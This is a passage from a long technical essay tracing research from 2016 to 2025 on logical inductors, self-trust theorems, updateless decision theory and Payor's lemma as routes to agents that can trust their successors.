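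The reason is that a trader could buy one share in φₙ whenever its price on day n is below 0.99, then wait for a proof before buying again. It would never have more than $1 at risk, and each purchase would eventually earn more than a cent. If the price fell below 0.99 on infinitely many days, the trader would exploit the market. The same argument works for any threshold below 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2. PA can prove this for any particular input by running the program, but it cannot prove it for all inputs at once. The sentences "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" are quick to write down, so the inductor learns to give the nth one a probability near 1 by day n, possibly long before it could run the program on that input. If 0, 1 and 2 are the safe outputs, the inductor is confident that the program will behave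 safely without predicting what it will do. This is the kind of abstract reasoning about a successor that the Vingean principle calls for.

### Trusting a later price

An inductor can also reason about itself, because it is a program and the sentences it assigns probabilities to include claims about what programs output. Garrabrant and colleagues compare its beliefs on day n with its beliefs on a later day, f(n). They call f a deferral function if f(n) always comes after n and a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). The functions n + 1, 2n and 2ⁿ qualify. The limit on computing time lets an efficient trader recognise the later day when it arrives.

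The theorems about logical inductors cover both sentences and uncertain quantities between 0 and 1, such as the output of a long calculation. The inductor's expectation of a quantity X on day n, written Eₙ(X), is calculated from the prices of sentences about X. On day 4, for instance, it is the average of four prices. If "X > 0" costs 1.0, "X > 0.25" costs 0.8, "X > 0.5" costs 0.4 and "X > 0.75" costs 0.2, the expectation is 0.6. The number of sentences grows by one each day, so the calculation becomes more precise.

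The first theorem, on expected future expectations, is that for any sequence of quantities X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on that a program can efficiently write down,

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ)"),

where ≈ means that the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. What the inductor expects today is nearly what it expects to expect later. The quotation marks matter because the inductor works with a description of its later calculation, not with the result, which it usually cannot obtain by day n.

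Applied to the truth of sentences, this becomes the theorem of no expected net update:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Pₘ(φₙ)").

Suppose it failed, and on many days a sentence cost 0.50 while the market's expectation of its later price was 0.60. A trader could buy a share in the sentence for 0.50 and sell, for 0.60, a bundle of shares that would pay out the later price. On the later day, it could sell its share for that price and use the money to pay what it owed on the bundle. It would keep about 0.10 each time, whatever the later price was.

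In ordinary probability theory, the probability a reasoner gives a claim today equals the probability she expects, on average, to give it after new observations. A detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is guilty should already believe it today. Logical induction extends this principle to what the reasoner will learn by thinking.

But an agent needs more than this balance before it defers to its later self. It also has to know that φ is more likely to be true when its later price for φ is high. Suppose the later price will be 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, whether or not φ is true. If today's price is 0.5, it matches the expected later price, yet the later price contains no information about φ.

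A third theorem provides this. Let w be a weight between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the prices up to day m and that a program can work out efficiently from them. Then

Eₙ("Xₙ · w") ≈ Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ) · w").

The weight selects certain situations, such as those where the later price is high. The balance must now hold within those situations as well as overall, which rules out a later price unrelated to the truth.

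The self-trust theorem follows when the weight marks the cases in which the later price exceeds some threshold p. The weight cannot jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold, because it has to be continuous. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore soften the threshold. The weight is 0 if the later price is p or less, rises in a straight line as the price goes from p to p + δ, where δ is some small positive number, and is 1 above that. Writing 1(φ) for the quantity that is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, the theorem is that

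Eₙ("1(φₙ) · w") ≥ p · Eₙ("w"),

apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows.

The proof applies the third theorem with 1(φₙ) as the quantity, which makes the left side nearly equal to Eₙ("Pₘ(φₙ) · w"). The later price is above p wherever w is above 0, so this expectation is at least p times the expected weight, Eₙ("w"). Dividing both sides by Eₙ("w") gives the informal reading that if the inductor's later price for a sentence will exceed p, the inductor should give that sentence a probability of at least p today.

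### A price of 0.5 today and above 0.9 later

Suppose today's price for φ is 0.5. The inductor assigns probability 0.3 to a later price of 0.96, probability 0.1 to 0.92, and probability 0.6 to 0.20. The expected later price is then 0.288 + 0.092 + 0.12 = 0.5, as the theorem of no expected net update requires.

Suppose the inductor is asked what to believe about φ if φ's later price will exceed 0.9. With a threshold of 0.9 and δ = 0.04, the weight rises from 0 at a price of 0.9 to 1 at 0.94, so a later price of 0.92 has a weight of 0.5.

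| Later price | Probability today | Weight | Probability × weight | Probability × weight × later price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.288 |
| 0.92 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.046 |
| 0.20 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.35 | 0.334 |

The third theorem makes the expected value of 1(φ) · w about 0.334. Dividing by the expected weight of 0.35 gives about 0.95, which is the probability the inductor gives φ assuming its later price will exceed 0.9. The self-trust theorem alone guarantees only that this probability is at least 0.9. The price today is still 0.5, because the inductor does not know which later price it will reach.

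The calculation leaves out the error, which matters most when the later price is unlikely to exceed the threshold. If the expected weight were only 0.01 and the error 0.005, the theorem would guarantee only that the expected value of 1(φ) · w was at least 0.9 × 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.004. Dividing by 0.01 gives 0.4, far below the 0.9 threshold. An inductor therefore has much weaker grounds for deferring to a later price that it considers very unlikely, unless the error has become very small.

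The theorem would also be false with a sharp threshold. Let φ be the sentence "the price of φ on day m will be below 0.5". If the price on day m is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so the inductor should give φ probability 0 conditional on such a price. A theorem with a sharp threshold at 0.5 would require that conditional probability to be at least 0.5.

With the softened threshold, the inductor avoids the contradiction. Its later price for φ will be extremely close to 0.5, but it cannot predict whether that price will be above or below 0.5. If the weight starts to rise at 0.5, it will be almost zero even if the price is slightly above 0.5, so the theorem requires almost nothing. If the weight starts to rise at 0.45 and reaches 1 at 0.49, it will be 1 whichever side of 0.5 the price is on. The inductor then gives φ a probability of about 0.5, which is above 0.45 as required. Garrabrant and colleagues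 regard this as an advantage because the inductor trusts its later prices in general but can still recognise that its current prices are better for certain paradoxical sentences.

These theorems would be of little use if the later prices were inaccurate. The agents in the procrastination paradox also trust their later selves, but mistakenly. Garrabrant and colleagues show that an inductor's prices are calibrated in the following sense. Suppose a program can efficiently write down a sequence of sentences, each of which the theory can prove or disprove. If infinitely many of them have prices near 0.8, and the proportion of true sentences among these approaches a fixed value, then that value is about 0.8.

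The proportion of true sentences in a sequence does not always approach a fixed value. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, in which every sentence in a block means that the same very distant digit of π is even. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of 0.5. But after a block of a billion true sentences, its past probabilities will look far too low, and after a later block of a trillion false ones, they will look far too high. The reasoner's later self may deserve trust here even though its record does not show it.

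### Consistency up to any finite bound

A proof-based parent could not prove that its own theory was consistent, but a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic (PA) can become confident in a limited form of PA's consistency. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1 as n increases.

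This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem. For any particular n, PA can prove the sentence by checking all proofs up to that length, just as it could prove each C(n) in Herreshoff's chain. The inductor learns the pattern and believes each sentence long before the check could finish. It can learn to trust stronger theories in the same way. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor for PA comes to believe that ZFC has no short contradiction, where "short" can mean any length that a computable function gives.

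A program that assumed every theory consistent until it found a contradiction would do as well on these sentences, but it would also trust an inconsistent theory until it found the contradiction, which might take an extremely long time. If a program can efficiently list a sequence of inconsistent theories, a logical inductor learns to assign probability near 1 to "the nth theory is inconsistent" by day n, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by then.

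PA can neither prove nor refute the general statement that PA is consistent, however, so the probability a logical inductor assigns to it approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1, which need not be high. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable procedure can have consistent beliefs in the limit and also become certain of every true statement of the form "for every n, X holds" as it sees more and more cases, though such certainty might be desirable.

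The result for the soundness schema is similar to the one for consistency. For any given φ and length, PA can prove "if φ has a PA proof of at most this length, then φ is true". If such a proof exists, PA proves φ, and if none exists, PA can prove that by a finite check. An inductor can therefore learn to believe such sentences for a sequence of φ's and rapidly growing lengths.

This would help the agent in the notebook problem. If it knows a limit on how long its earlier proof could have been, it has reason to be nearly certain that the statement it wrote down is true, without reconstructing the proof.

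Without a limit on proof length, the sentence is □φ → φ, and Löb's theorem still limits the inductor's confidence in it. PA proves this sentence only if it proves φ, and an inductor's probability for a sentence that PA does not prove never approaches 1. If PA does not prove φ, the inductor therefore remains at least slightly unsure that a proof of φ would make φ true. The self-trust theorem does not contradict Löb's theorem, because it does not make PA prove anything new. Garrabrant and colleagues prove it about the inductor from outside, and it concerns probabilities. Its softened thresholds allow the same kind of small loss that Armstrong had found necessary.

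### A later self, but not a new design

The trust is Vingean in the full sense. If f(n) is 2ⁿ, the later self for day 100 is the inductor on day 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. By then the deductive process will have published vastly more theorems, and the inductor will have taken far more traders into account. The inductor on day 100 cannot calculate the later price, but the theorems only use a description of it.

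Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the work, that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". But the theorems establish this trust only in the limit and put no bound on the error on any particular day. If the prices of the first million days were replaced with arbitrary ones, the market would still be a logical inductor, because no efficient trader could turn a million days of bad prices into unlimited profits.

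Better analysis of the algorithm cannot remove this difficulty entirely. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can take any theorem and any margin of error and return a day after which the inductor's price for that theorem stays within that margin of 1. With such a function, a program could decide whether any given sentence was a theorem, which is impossible. They also describe the algorithm as impractical. In 2025 and 2026, work on Bayesian logical induction returned to the problem of limited computing power.

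An agent considering a rewrite has to make a single decision at a definite time. It may be able to place the question "is this rewrite safe?" in a sequence of similar questions, but the self-trust theorem applies only from some point in the sequence onward, without identifying that point. The agent also cannot direct the inductor to concentrate on the question it has to decide because, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, the algorithm has no way to select which questions to work on.

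The theorems also concern only beliefs. In the suggester-verifier design, the successor's code linked its actions to its proofs. A logical inductor outputs prices and takes no actions, so it has no such link. Logical induction supplied one of the two things Yudkowsky had asked for in 2013, a computable theory, but not the other, a self-modifying agent that used it. Researchers spent much of the next eight years trying to build agents on logical inductors.

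Finally, the later self has to be the same inductor. The argument for no expected net update relied on a trader who buys a share today and sells it later in the same market. If a differently designed inductor took over in between, the trader could not count on selling at the new prices. Two inductors for PA agree in the limit about everything PA can prove or refute, but may permanently assign different probabilities to sentences PA leaves open. The theorems provide no reason for one to defer to the other on those sentences.

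This excludes most of what self-improvement would involve, such as a faster algorithm or a better way of combining evidence. It includes the case that was so difficult for proof-based agents, in which an agent leaves its code unchanged and hands the decision to its later self. In the limit, a logical inductor can trust its later self's beliefs, even if the later self has had exponentially longer to think.

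## Why trusted beliefs did not yield trusted actions, 2016 to 2024

To choose among actions, an agent has to judge the worth of each, including those it will reject. A logical inductor learns from bets that pay out, but bets about a rejected action never do. MIRI's researchers ran into this problem soon after the 2016 paper, when they tried to build a theory of action on logical induction.

### Five dollars or ten

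*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant 2017) describes the problem using an agent that cares only about money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill each day. The agent asks a logical inductor how much money to expect from taking each bill, then takes the one with the higher estimate. Garrabrant shows that some logical inductors would make this agent take the $5 every day forever.

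A bet about what happens if the agent takes a particular bill is void if the agent takes the other one, and everyone gets their money back. Suppose one trader starts with most of the wealth in the market, enough to set both prices. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5 and nothing if it takes the $10. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. The trader's bet about the $5 was correct and its bet about the $10 is void, so the trader has lost nothing and can do the same the next day. No other trader can profit by betting against the absurd price, because every bet about the $10 is void.

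None of this violates the self-trust theorem, under which an inductor defers to its later probabilities. The inductor correctly predicts that its later self will expect taking the $10 to yield nothing. The later self also has no record of mistakes. The statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is vacuously true, because the agent does not take the $10.

The problem is older than logical induction. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill by searching for proofs about what each choice would yield. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this is better. Let P be "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If P were provable, a long enough search would find the proof and the agent would take the $5, which would make P true. The agent's theory can prove that P is true if P is provable, so by Löb's theorem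 it proves P, and the agent takes the $5.

Suppose the agent is choosing between keeping its code, worth $5, and handing control to a new program, worth $10. If the inductor undervalues handing over control, the agent keeps its code and never discovers the mistake. If the inductor overvalues it, the agent hands over control, and the mistake becomes apparent only once the new program is in control. The self-trust theorem relates today's price to a later price in the same market. If neither price reflects experience of the new program, their agreement gives the agent no reason to install or reject it.

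### Trying everything

Garrabrant considers an agent that learns about both bills by taking each at random with some small probability, say 1 per cent, whatever the prices are. Bets about the $10 then sometimes pay out, the rich trader loses money, and the agent learns to take the $10 nearly every day. It would not be enough for the inductor to regard each action as possible, because a trader loses a conditional bet only if the agent takes the action.

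But an agent that makes many kinds of decisions would sooner or later do something disastrous this way. If it installs a bad successor at random, it may never get the chance to correct the mistake.

Exploration can also mislead an agent, because other agents may be able to predict a deliberate action but not a random one. Garrabrant adds a large reward for being expected to take the $5. Suppose the agent gets the bill plus $100 times the probability the inductor assigned in advance to its taking the $5. An agent that takes the $5 except when it explores has a probability of 0.99, so it earns 5 + 99 = $104. On the rare days when it takes the $10 at random, it earns 10 + 99 = $109, because the inductor could not predict the random choice. It therefore learns that taking the $10 earns $5 more, and switches. The probability of its taking the $5 then falls to 0.01, and it earns 10 + 1 = $11 a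 day.

One reader pointed out that an agent with a provability oracle can handle the original choice without exploring, so the fault might lie in the inductor's approximation. Another replied that making the inductor logically consistent and certain of everything already proved would fix this case too. The agent would then know that the $10 bill yields $10. According to this reply, the hard cases are those in which the agent cannot prove what an action would lead to and has to generalise from experience. A successor too complex to predict is one such case.

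### Trusting what the later self knows but not what it does

Garrabrant's other obstacle arises even if the agent can value every action correctly. A powerful predictor knows everything about the agent except a random bit b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent will see b and then choose a bill. If b is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the $5 if b had been 0.

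If the agent sees that b is 0, no reward is at stake, so it takes the $10. If it sees that b is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done if b were 0, so it also takes the $10. It earns $10 either way. An agent committed to taking the $5 when b is 0 would earn $5 half the time and $110 the other half, or $57.50 on average.

The agent can work this out before it sees b, and would like to commit itself or switch to another decision theory. It trusts its later self's beliefs, since the later self will know what b is, and objects only to what the later self will do with that knowledge. Garrabrant argues that such situations are common. For example, someone who has no secret may still refuse to answer a question, despite some social harm, so that refusing would reveal nothing if they did have one.

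An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT) takes the $5 when b is 0, because it chooses the action or policy it would have wanted to commit to given its beliefs before making any observations, including b. This works when b is something the agent observes, such as a coin flip. It is much harder when b is the result of a calculation, because the agent has to return to the beliefs it had before calculating. Demski calls an inductor's early beliefs a terrible prior, since they can be almost anything.

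*Universal Inductors*, written just after the 2016 paper came out, proposed another way of viewing logical induction that was meant to support an updateless theory, but it did not work. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that the construction confuses uncertainty about which logical theory holds with uncertainty about computations. The two differ because all consistent theories with enough arithmetic give the same result for a finite calculation. In May 2017, *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* examined whether a method for valuing untaken actions would also solve updatelessness. It offered a "somewhat plausible substitute" that depended on having such a method.

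### The attempt of August 2018

Other work addressed more directly when an agent would keep its own way of choosing. *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024) credits Sam Eisenstat with a limited tiling result for logical inductors. It shows that an inductor comes to value its own choices at least as highly as those of certain other programs, over a fixed number of steps. But the result assumes that the inductor can efficiently work out what those programs would do, which avoids most of the difficulty of trusting a successor it cannot predict.

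In August 2018 the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor tried to prove, in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, that an agent that maximises expected utility would choose to remain one. At each step, the program in charge outputs an action and the program that will be in charge next, which may be itself. The maximiser, M, runs each program in a limited set to see which action and next program that program would choose. M then picks the action and next program with the highest expected utility, given that M itself picks them. The utility depends on the whole sequence of actions, but M refers to future actions only as "whatever this program and its successors do".

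The proof needs four assumptions:

- M values "whatever I choose" as highly as the option it actually chooses. Some agents don't. Imagine one that wins a game only if a very good predictor fails to guess whether it will say heads or tails. If it values each answer by what would have happened had it said that and the guess stayed the same, it will give heads and tails a value of 0.5 each, but "whatever I say" a value of 0.
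- The environment is fair, so learning that M chose an action is not in itself bad news about that action. An environment that fined every choice made by a maximiser would be unfair.
- M can work out what any rival program would do, and can do the same itself. Suppose there is a prize for performing a certain dance, and M is unsure of the steps. It may prefer to hand control to a program that knows them. If M can see which step the program would take next, it can copy that step and stay in charge.
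- M trusts its later estimates even after supposing something about its later choice. Supposing that it will choose x at the next step, what it now expects the utility to be equals what it now expects its later estimate to be.

Suppose that M, acting at step n − 1, strictly prefers handing control to a rival program B over keeping it. Diffractor derives a contradiction roughly as follows.

1. At step n, B would take some action y and put some program C in charge next.
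2. If M were still in charge at step n, it would know this and could also choose y and C. Since it picks the best option by its own estimates, its choice would be worth at least as much as y and C.
3. M values "whatever I choose" as highly as that choice, so at step n it would value keeping M in charge at least as highly as choosing y and C.
4. The environment is fair, so y and C are worth the same whether M or B chooses them. At step n, M would therefore value keeping itself in charge at least as highly as having installed B.
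5. M can prove all this at step n − 1. Because it trusts its later estimates, it must already value keeping itself in charge at least as highly as installing B, which contradicts the supposition.

If M also breaks ties in its own favour, it stays in charge forever. M never needs to know which option it will choose at step n, so the argument satisfies the Vingean principle for M's own later choices.

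But M has to know what B will do, and Diffractor acknowledges that one program in the setting is clearly more powerful than the rest. I think this limits the result more than any gap in the proof does. Even if all four assumptions held, the theorem would explain only why a maximiser has no reason to hand control to programs whose actions it can predict, and would not help M decide whether to install a program smarter than itself.

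The proof also conflicts with exploration. An agent that sometimes acts at random does not always pick the best option, so step 2 fails. But if the agent never explores, it has no sound basis for valuing the options it rejects, and its beliefs about them can become self-fulfilling. For example, it might believe that it would take a certain action only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so avoid that action. The $10 bill causes the same problem here, although the proof never mentions it.

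Diffractor listed other weaknesses. The proof relies on exact equalities, but a logical inductor satisfies the corresponding properties only in the limit. Diffractor had also not worked out what the agent would do in the procrastination paradox. However, the proof uses only one step of lookahead, which might keep small errors from accumulating over a long line of successors.

A commenter objected to the assumption about later estimates, pointing out that a logical inductor does not become certain of every true sentence, even in the limit. Diffractor answered that the assumption was meant only for facts that would be settled by step n, such as which action M had just taken. Later in the exchange, Diffractor reported being less confident than before that the assumption held in general.

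### Why a threshold is easier than a maximum

In 2019, results on Vingean reflection still covered only satisficers and similarly limited procedures. In *Embedded Agency*, published that year, Demski and Garrabrant called for results about more useful procedures under weaker assumptions.

The $10 bill helps explain why satisficers came first. A satisficer only has to establish that its successor's action will be good enough, which it may be able to do from the successor's code. A maximiser also has to establish that no other action would have been better, so it needs values for actions that nobody will take.

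UDT adds a problem because the agent has so many policies to compare. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an updateless agent chooses how to react to every possible observation. With 20 possible observations and two actions for each, it has 2²⁰ policies to compare, or more than a million. The earlier self has to make this comparison for its later self, even though the later self is supposed to be more capable.

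A more cautious procedure may not tile either. A quantilizer picks at random from the best options, say the top 1 per cent, in a set that people trust on the whole. This limits the damage from overestimating an option. But Demski and Garrabrant see no special reason for a quantilizer to keep this procedure when it modifies itself or builds another agent.

### An updateless theory for logical inductors

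Work on UDT for logical inductors resumed in the summer of 2023, when Martín Soto, a graduate student in logic, took it up with Demski during a fellowship at PIBBSS, an AI safety research programme. Soto lists the result as a technical report, "Logically Updateless Decision-Making", with Demski and Alex Appel as co-authors.

Demski explains that they added rationality conditions to those of logical induction to define a version of UDT. Logical induction allows an agent's beliefs about very long sentences to be almost arbitrary at any given time, but UDT needs sensible beliefs about some of these sentences. One condition that Demski credits to Soto is universal instantiation, which requires an agent who believes "for every x, φ(x)" to believe φ(c) just as strongly, however long c's description is. An agent confident that a program is safe on every input would then also be confident that it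 is safe on an input too long for the agent to have considered.

The authors also wanted a tiling result. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto describes the property they wanted as "not needing commitments", meaning that an agent should act just as it would if it could bind itself to a policy in advance. They did not prove that their theory had this property, and the work produced no tiling theorem. Demski later called their version of UDT "not a very good one".

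Soto came to think that part of the difficulty was a tradeoff rather than a technical problem. An agent that lets its choice depend on later information can respond better in some situations, but in others its opponents can exploit this dependence. Which effect matters more depends on the agent's starting beliefs, and Soto doubts that any rule can settle the question for all of them. If Soto is right, better mathematics might produce a coherent updateless agent that still makes bad commitments.

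A commenter who had read the technical report proposed settling for an agent that is updateless about observations but always uses the results of its own calculations. When this led to worse results, the agent could commit itself in another way, such as by building another agent. But an agent that sometimes has to build a different kind of agent to do well does not tile, so this would abandon the property that the 2023 work sought. Soto replied that the agent would also have to choose its commitment before it had thought much, and might choose badly.

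### The people who were left

MIRI's priorities changed during these years. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its newer research private by default, so the public record may understate what its staff did. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication before research. Demski still worked there in 2023, when he, Oesterheld and Conitzer wrote *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. The paper criticises theories of rational choice for assuming that agents can perform every relevant calculation.

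Few others wrote publicly about tiling. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an index of posts on the subject, lists only one between Diffractor's attempt in August 2018 and Demski's announcement on 8 August 2024 that he was leaving MIRI and looking for funding. Such an index is incomplete, but omissions are unlikely to explain a six-year gap. According to *Martín Soto CV*, Soto moved in October 2023 to the Center on Long-Term Risk, where he modelled conflict between AI systems, though he continued some work on decision theory with Demski.

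On 1 November 2024 Demski invited people to work with him on tiling through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. Participants would give ten hours a week from January to April 2025. Demski had no funding for the project and asked for support on Patreon. Of the people who had worked on tiling, he knew of no one else who still did. He thought timelines were part of the reason, since tiling results were still far from offering non-obvious practical advice.

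Demski had by then lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thought results about probabilities could be strong enough, with solutions that looked less suspicious. He also thought maximising expected value was a better model of an agent than proving every action safe. He expected the easiest new theorems to come from work on logical uncertainty, and said many ideas and results, including his work with Soto, had never been published. When a commenter asked whether the work mainly needed philosophical or mathematical skill, he said some parts were ready to be treated as mathematics, but new tiling theorems would need new ideas.

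### A barrier or a shortage

This work does not prove that a maximiser cannot trust a successor it is unable to predict. Löb's theorem had ruled out the direct argument for proof-based agents, but the attempts described here produced no comparable theorem about probabilities. They did show that any positive theorem will need conditions. If an environment punishes agents for how they make decisions, those agents have a reason to change how they decide, and no proof can remove that reason. Agents also lack experience of actions they have never taken, and adding researchers would not supply it.

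Between 2016 and 2018, MIRI had several researchers working on these questions, including some who had developed logical induction. They identified the obstacles clearly but did not overcome them, so a shortage of people cannot explain why the early attempts failed. A shortage better explains the slow progress afterwards, when one of the few new attempts was a summer project whose results were still unpublished more than a year later.

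Demski was recruiting when he described the field as full of accessible problems, which is a reason to discount his optimism somewhat. But four months later, in March 2025, he and two co-authors sketched tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility, though they left limits on computing power largely to later work. The evidence therefore suggests that the problem was hard and too few people were working on it, rather than that it had been proven impossible.

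## New ways around Löb's theorem, 2023 to 2025

While Demski was losing interest in the Löbian approach, a few others went back to agents that reason only by proof. Their work began with a puzzle about cooperation and led to a new proposal for trusting successors.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Researchers at MIRI had studied a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's code. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) recalls one of these programs, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Suppose two copies of FairBot play each other, and let x be the statement "both players cooperate". If x is provable, each copy finds a proof that the other will cooperate,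 so both cooperate and x is true. This implication is itself provable from their code, so by Löb's theorem x is provable, and both cooperate.

Critch (2016) extended the result to programs with limited resources for finding proofs. Some earlier programs cooperated only if the opponent's code was identical to their own, so even a tiny difference prevented cooperation.

James Payor, who works on AI and theorem proving, found Löb's theorem unsatisfying as a model of how players choose. He wanted a player that cooperates when it proves that the others would cooperate if it cooperated. In February 2023, Andrew Critch published Payor's solution in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*.

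### Payor's lemma

Payor's lemma is that, for any sentence x,

if T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x.

The proof uses two of the facts behind Löb's theorem. If T proves a statement, T also proves that the statement is provable, and T can combine a proof of "if ψ then χ" with a proof of ψ to get a proof of χ. Suppose T proves □(□x → x) → x. Then T proves each of the following lines.

1. x → (□x → x). If x is true, it is true whether or not it is provable.
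2. □x → □(□x → x), because T can turn any proof of x into a proof of the weaker statement in line 1.
3. □x → x, from line 2 and the supposition.
4. □(□x → x), because T has just proved line 3.
5. x, from line 4 and the supposition.

Critch counted about six lines of logic in the proof, compared with about 18 in an argument that starts by proving Löb's theorem. The shorter proof needs no specially constructed sentence like the L in Löb's proof, and it never uses the step from □x to □□x.

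Demski later compared the two results in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025). He calls □x "belief", □x → x "reliability", and □(□x → x) "trust", meaning belief in one's own reliability. One can derive x with Löb's theorem by proving that belief in x makes x true, or with Payor's lemma by proving that trust makes x true.

Line 3 shows that any x that meets Payor's condition also meets Löb's, so the lemma proves nothing about ordinary provability that Löb's theorem doesn't. For ordinary provability the two conditions are equivalent, because by Löb's theorem trust in x already implies belief in x. Payor had written up several related constructions in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), and later added that they might be closer to using Löb's theorem than he had thought. The lemma's advantage is that it assumes less about □, so it may still hold when □ means something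 other than proof.

### Cooperating on verified trust

Critch applied the lemma to a group of three agents, A, B and C. Let E be "all three cooperate", and let □E now mean that each agent's theory proves E. The theories may differ, as long as each extends Peano arithmetic (PA). Each agent follows the same rule:

cooperate if your theory proves □E → E.

If all three theories prove □E → E, then all three agents cooperate. This is the condition □(□E → E) → E, and it follows directly from the agents' code. By the lemma, E is provable and everyone cooperates.

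In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Critch calls a group trustworthy if it will cooperate once it has verified that it will. A group can fail this condition, since a verifier can have bugs and a group of people can misunderstand itself. His agents cooperate once they verify that the group is trustworthy, and this decision rule is the lemma's condition. Agents that waited for a proof that the group will cooperate would also cooperate, but the proof would be longer, with A reasoning about what B thinks about C, and so on.

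The rule doesn't make an agent easy to exploit. Suppose C always defects and all three agents use the same theory. A can prove that E is false, so for A the sentence □E → E amounts to "E is not provable". A can't prove that, because doing so would prove its own theory consistent, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. So if A cooperates only when it finds the required proof, it will defect.

The lemma works equally well for bad outcomes. A commenter on Demski's comparison suggested calling □x → x "hope" instead of reliability, because it describes a willingness to bring about x once one believes in it. For a bad x, this would be "harmful fatalism". Agents therefore need some other reason to think x is worth bringing about before they adopt a rule like this.

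### The lemma with probabilities

Löb's theorem fails when one replaces proof with a high enough probability. This removes an obstacle to self-trust, but it also removes the argument that lets FairBots cooperate. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023), Demski showed that Payor's argument can survive the change. Let p(s) be the probability a system gives to the sentence s, and let B(s) mean that p(s) is above some fixed threshold c between 0 and 1. Demski assumes two rules:

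- If T proves a, then T proves p(a) = 1.
- If T proves a → b, then T proves p(a) ≤ p(b).

The probabilistic lemma is then

if T ⊢ B(B(x) → x) → x, then T ⊢ x.

The proof is the same as before, with B in place of □. Only line 2 needs care, because a system can believe both "if a then b" and a without believing b. With a threshold of 0.9, it might give probability 0.91 to each of those and only 0.82 to b. Repeating such steps would lower the threshold each time, which is also how the proof of Löb's theorem breaks down. Line 2 avoids this because it only moves from x to the weaker statement B(x) → x. T proves that x implies B(x) → x, so by the second rule B(x) → x is at least as probable as x.

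Demski did not regard this as a final result. The two rules are consistent, but only trivially, because a system could satisfy them by giving every sentence probability 1. To exclude that, he would add two more rules, that refutable sentences have probability 0 and that probabilities add up in the usual way. He had not shown that all four rules are consistent together for a system whose sentences can mention its own probabilities.

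*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) argues that Christiano's reflection principle, under which a system has nearly exact beliefs about its own probabilities, supplies the two rules. The paper also lets agents have different thresholds. If three agents require probabilities above 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, evidence that satisfies the most demanding one satisfies them all. But the argument treats "T proves it" and "the system is certain of it" as interchangeable, although a system of Christiano's kind is certain of many facts about its own probabilities that T cannot prove. In October 2024 the author added that the framing was somewhat confused and should not be taken literally, but stood by some of the core intuitions. Whether the rules hold for any useful system therefore remained unsettled.

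Demski also wanted a general way to make decisions, whereas Critch's rule is for a known game in which someone has already defined "cooperate". With Löb's theorem, an agent can work out what it can prove about the consequences of each available action, then take the action with the best provable consequences. But such agents can fail to cooperate merely because one uses a stronger theory than the other, even if each is confident that both theories are sound. In November 2025 Demski was looking for a counterpart based on Payor's lemma that would avoid this problem, but he did not yet have one for probabilities.

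### Chocolate and successors

Payor turned to successors in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), using a problem from *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, by the pseudonymous cousin_it. In the problem, a program, or bot, is either offered chocolate or given another bot's source code and asked whether it accepts that bot as its successor. It should say yes to the chocolate, and so should every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. It should also accept a broad range of successors.

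Payor calls a bot X good if, in every finite chain that starts with X and in which each bot accepts the next as its successor, every bot accepts the chocolate. The obvious design accepts the chocolate, and it accepts a successor Y exactly when the theory T proves that Y is good. If T is sound, the builders can see that a bot with this design is good.

But it cannot accept a copy of itself. For that, T would have to prove that the bot is good, which amounts to

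for every Y, □good(Y) → good(Y).

A bot Y that refuses chocolate causes the same difficulty as a wrong pair in the two registers, because the instance for Y implies that T is consistent, and a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

Payor's remedy changes what the bot has to prove. Call a bot X certified if

X accepts the chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, □certified(Y).

In other words, whenever X accepts a successor, there is a proof that the successor is certified in the same sense. The definition refers to itself only inside the box, so Gödel's technique of coding sentences as numbers makes it legitimate.

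The new bot accepts the chocolate, and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is certified. To accept a copy of itself, it has to find a proof in T that the copy is certified.

1. The copy accepts the chocolate. This is plain from its code.
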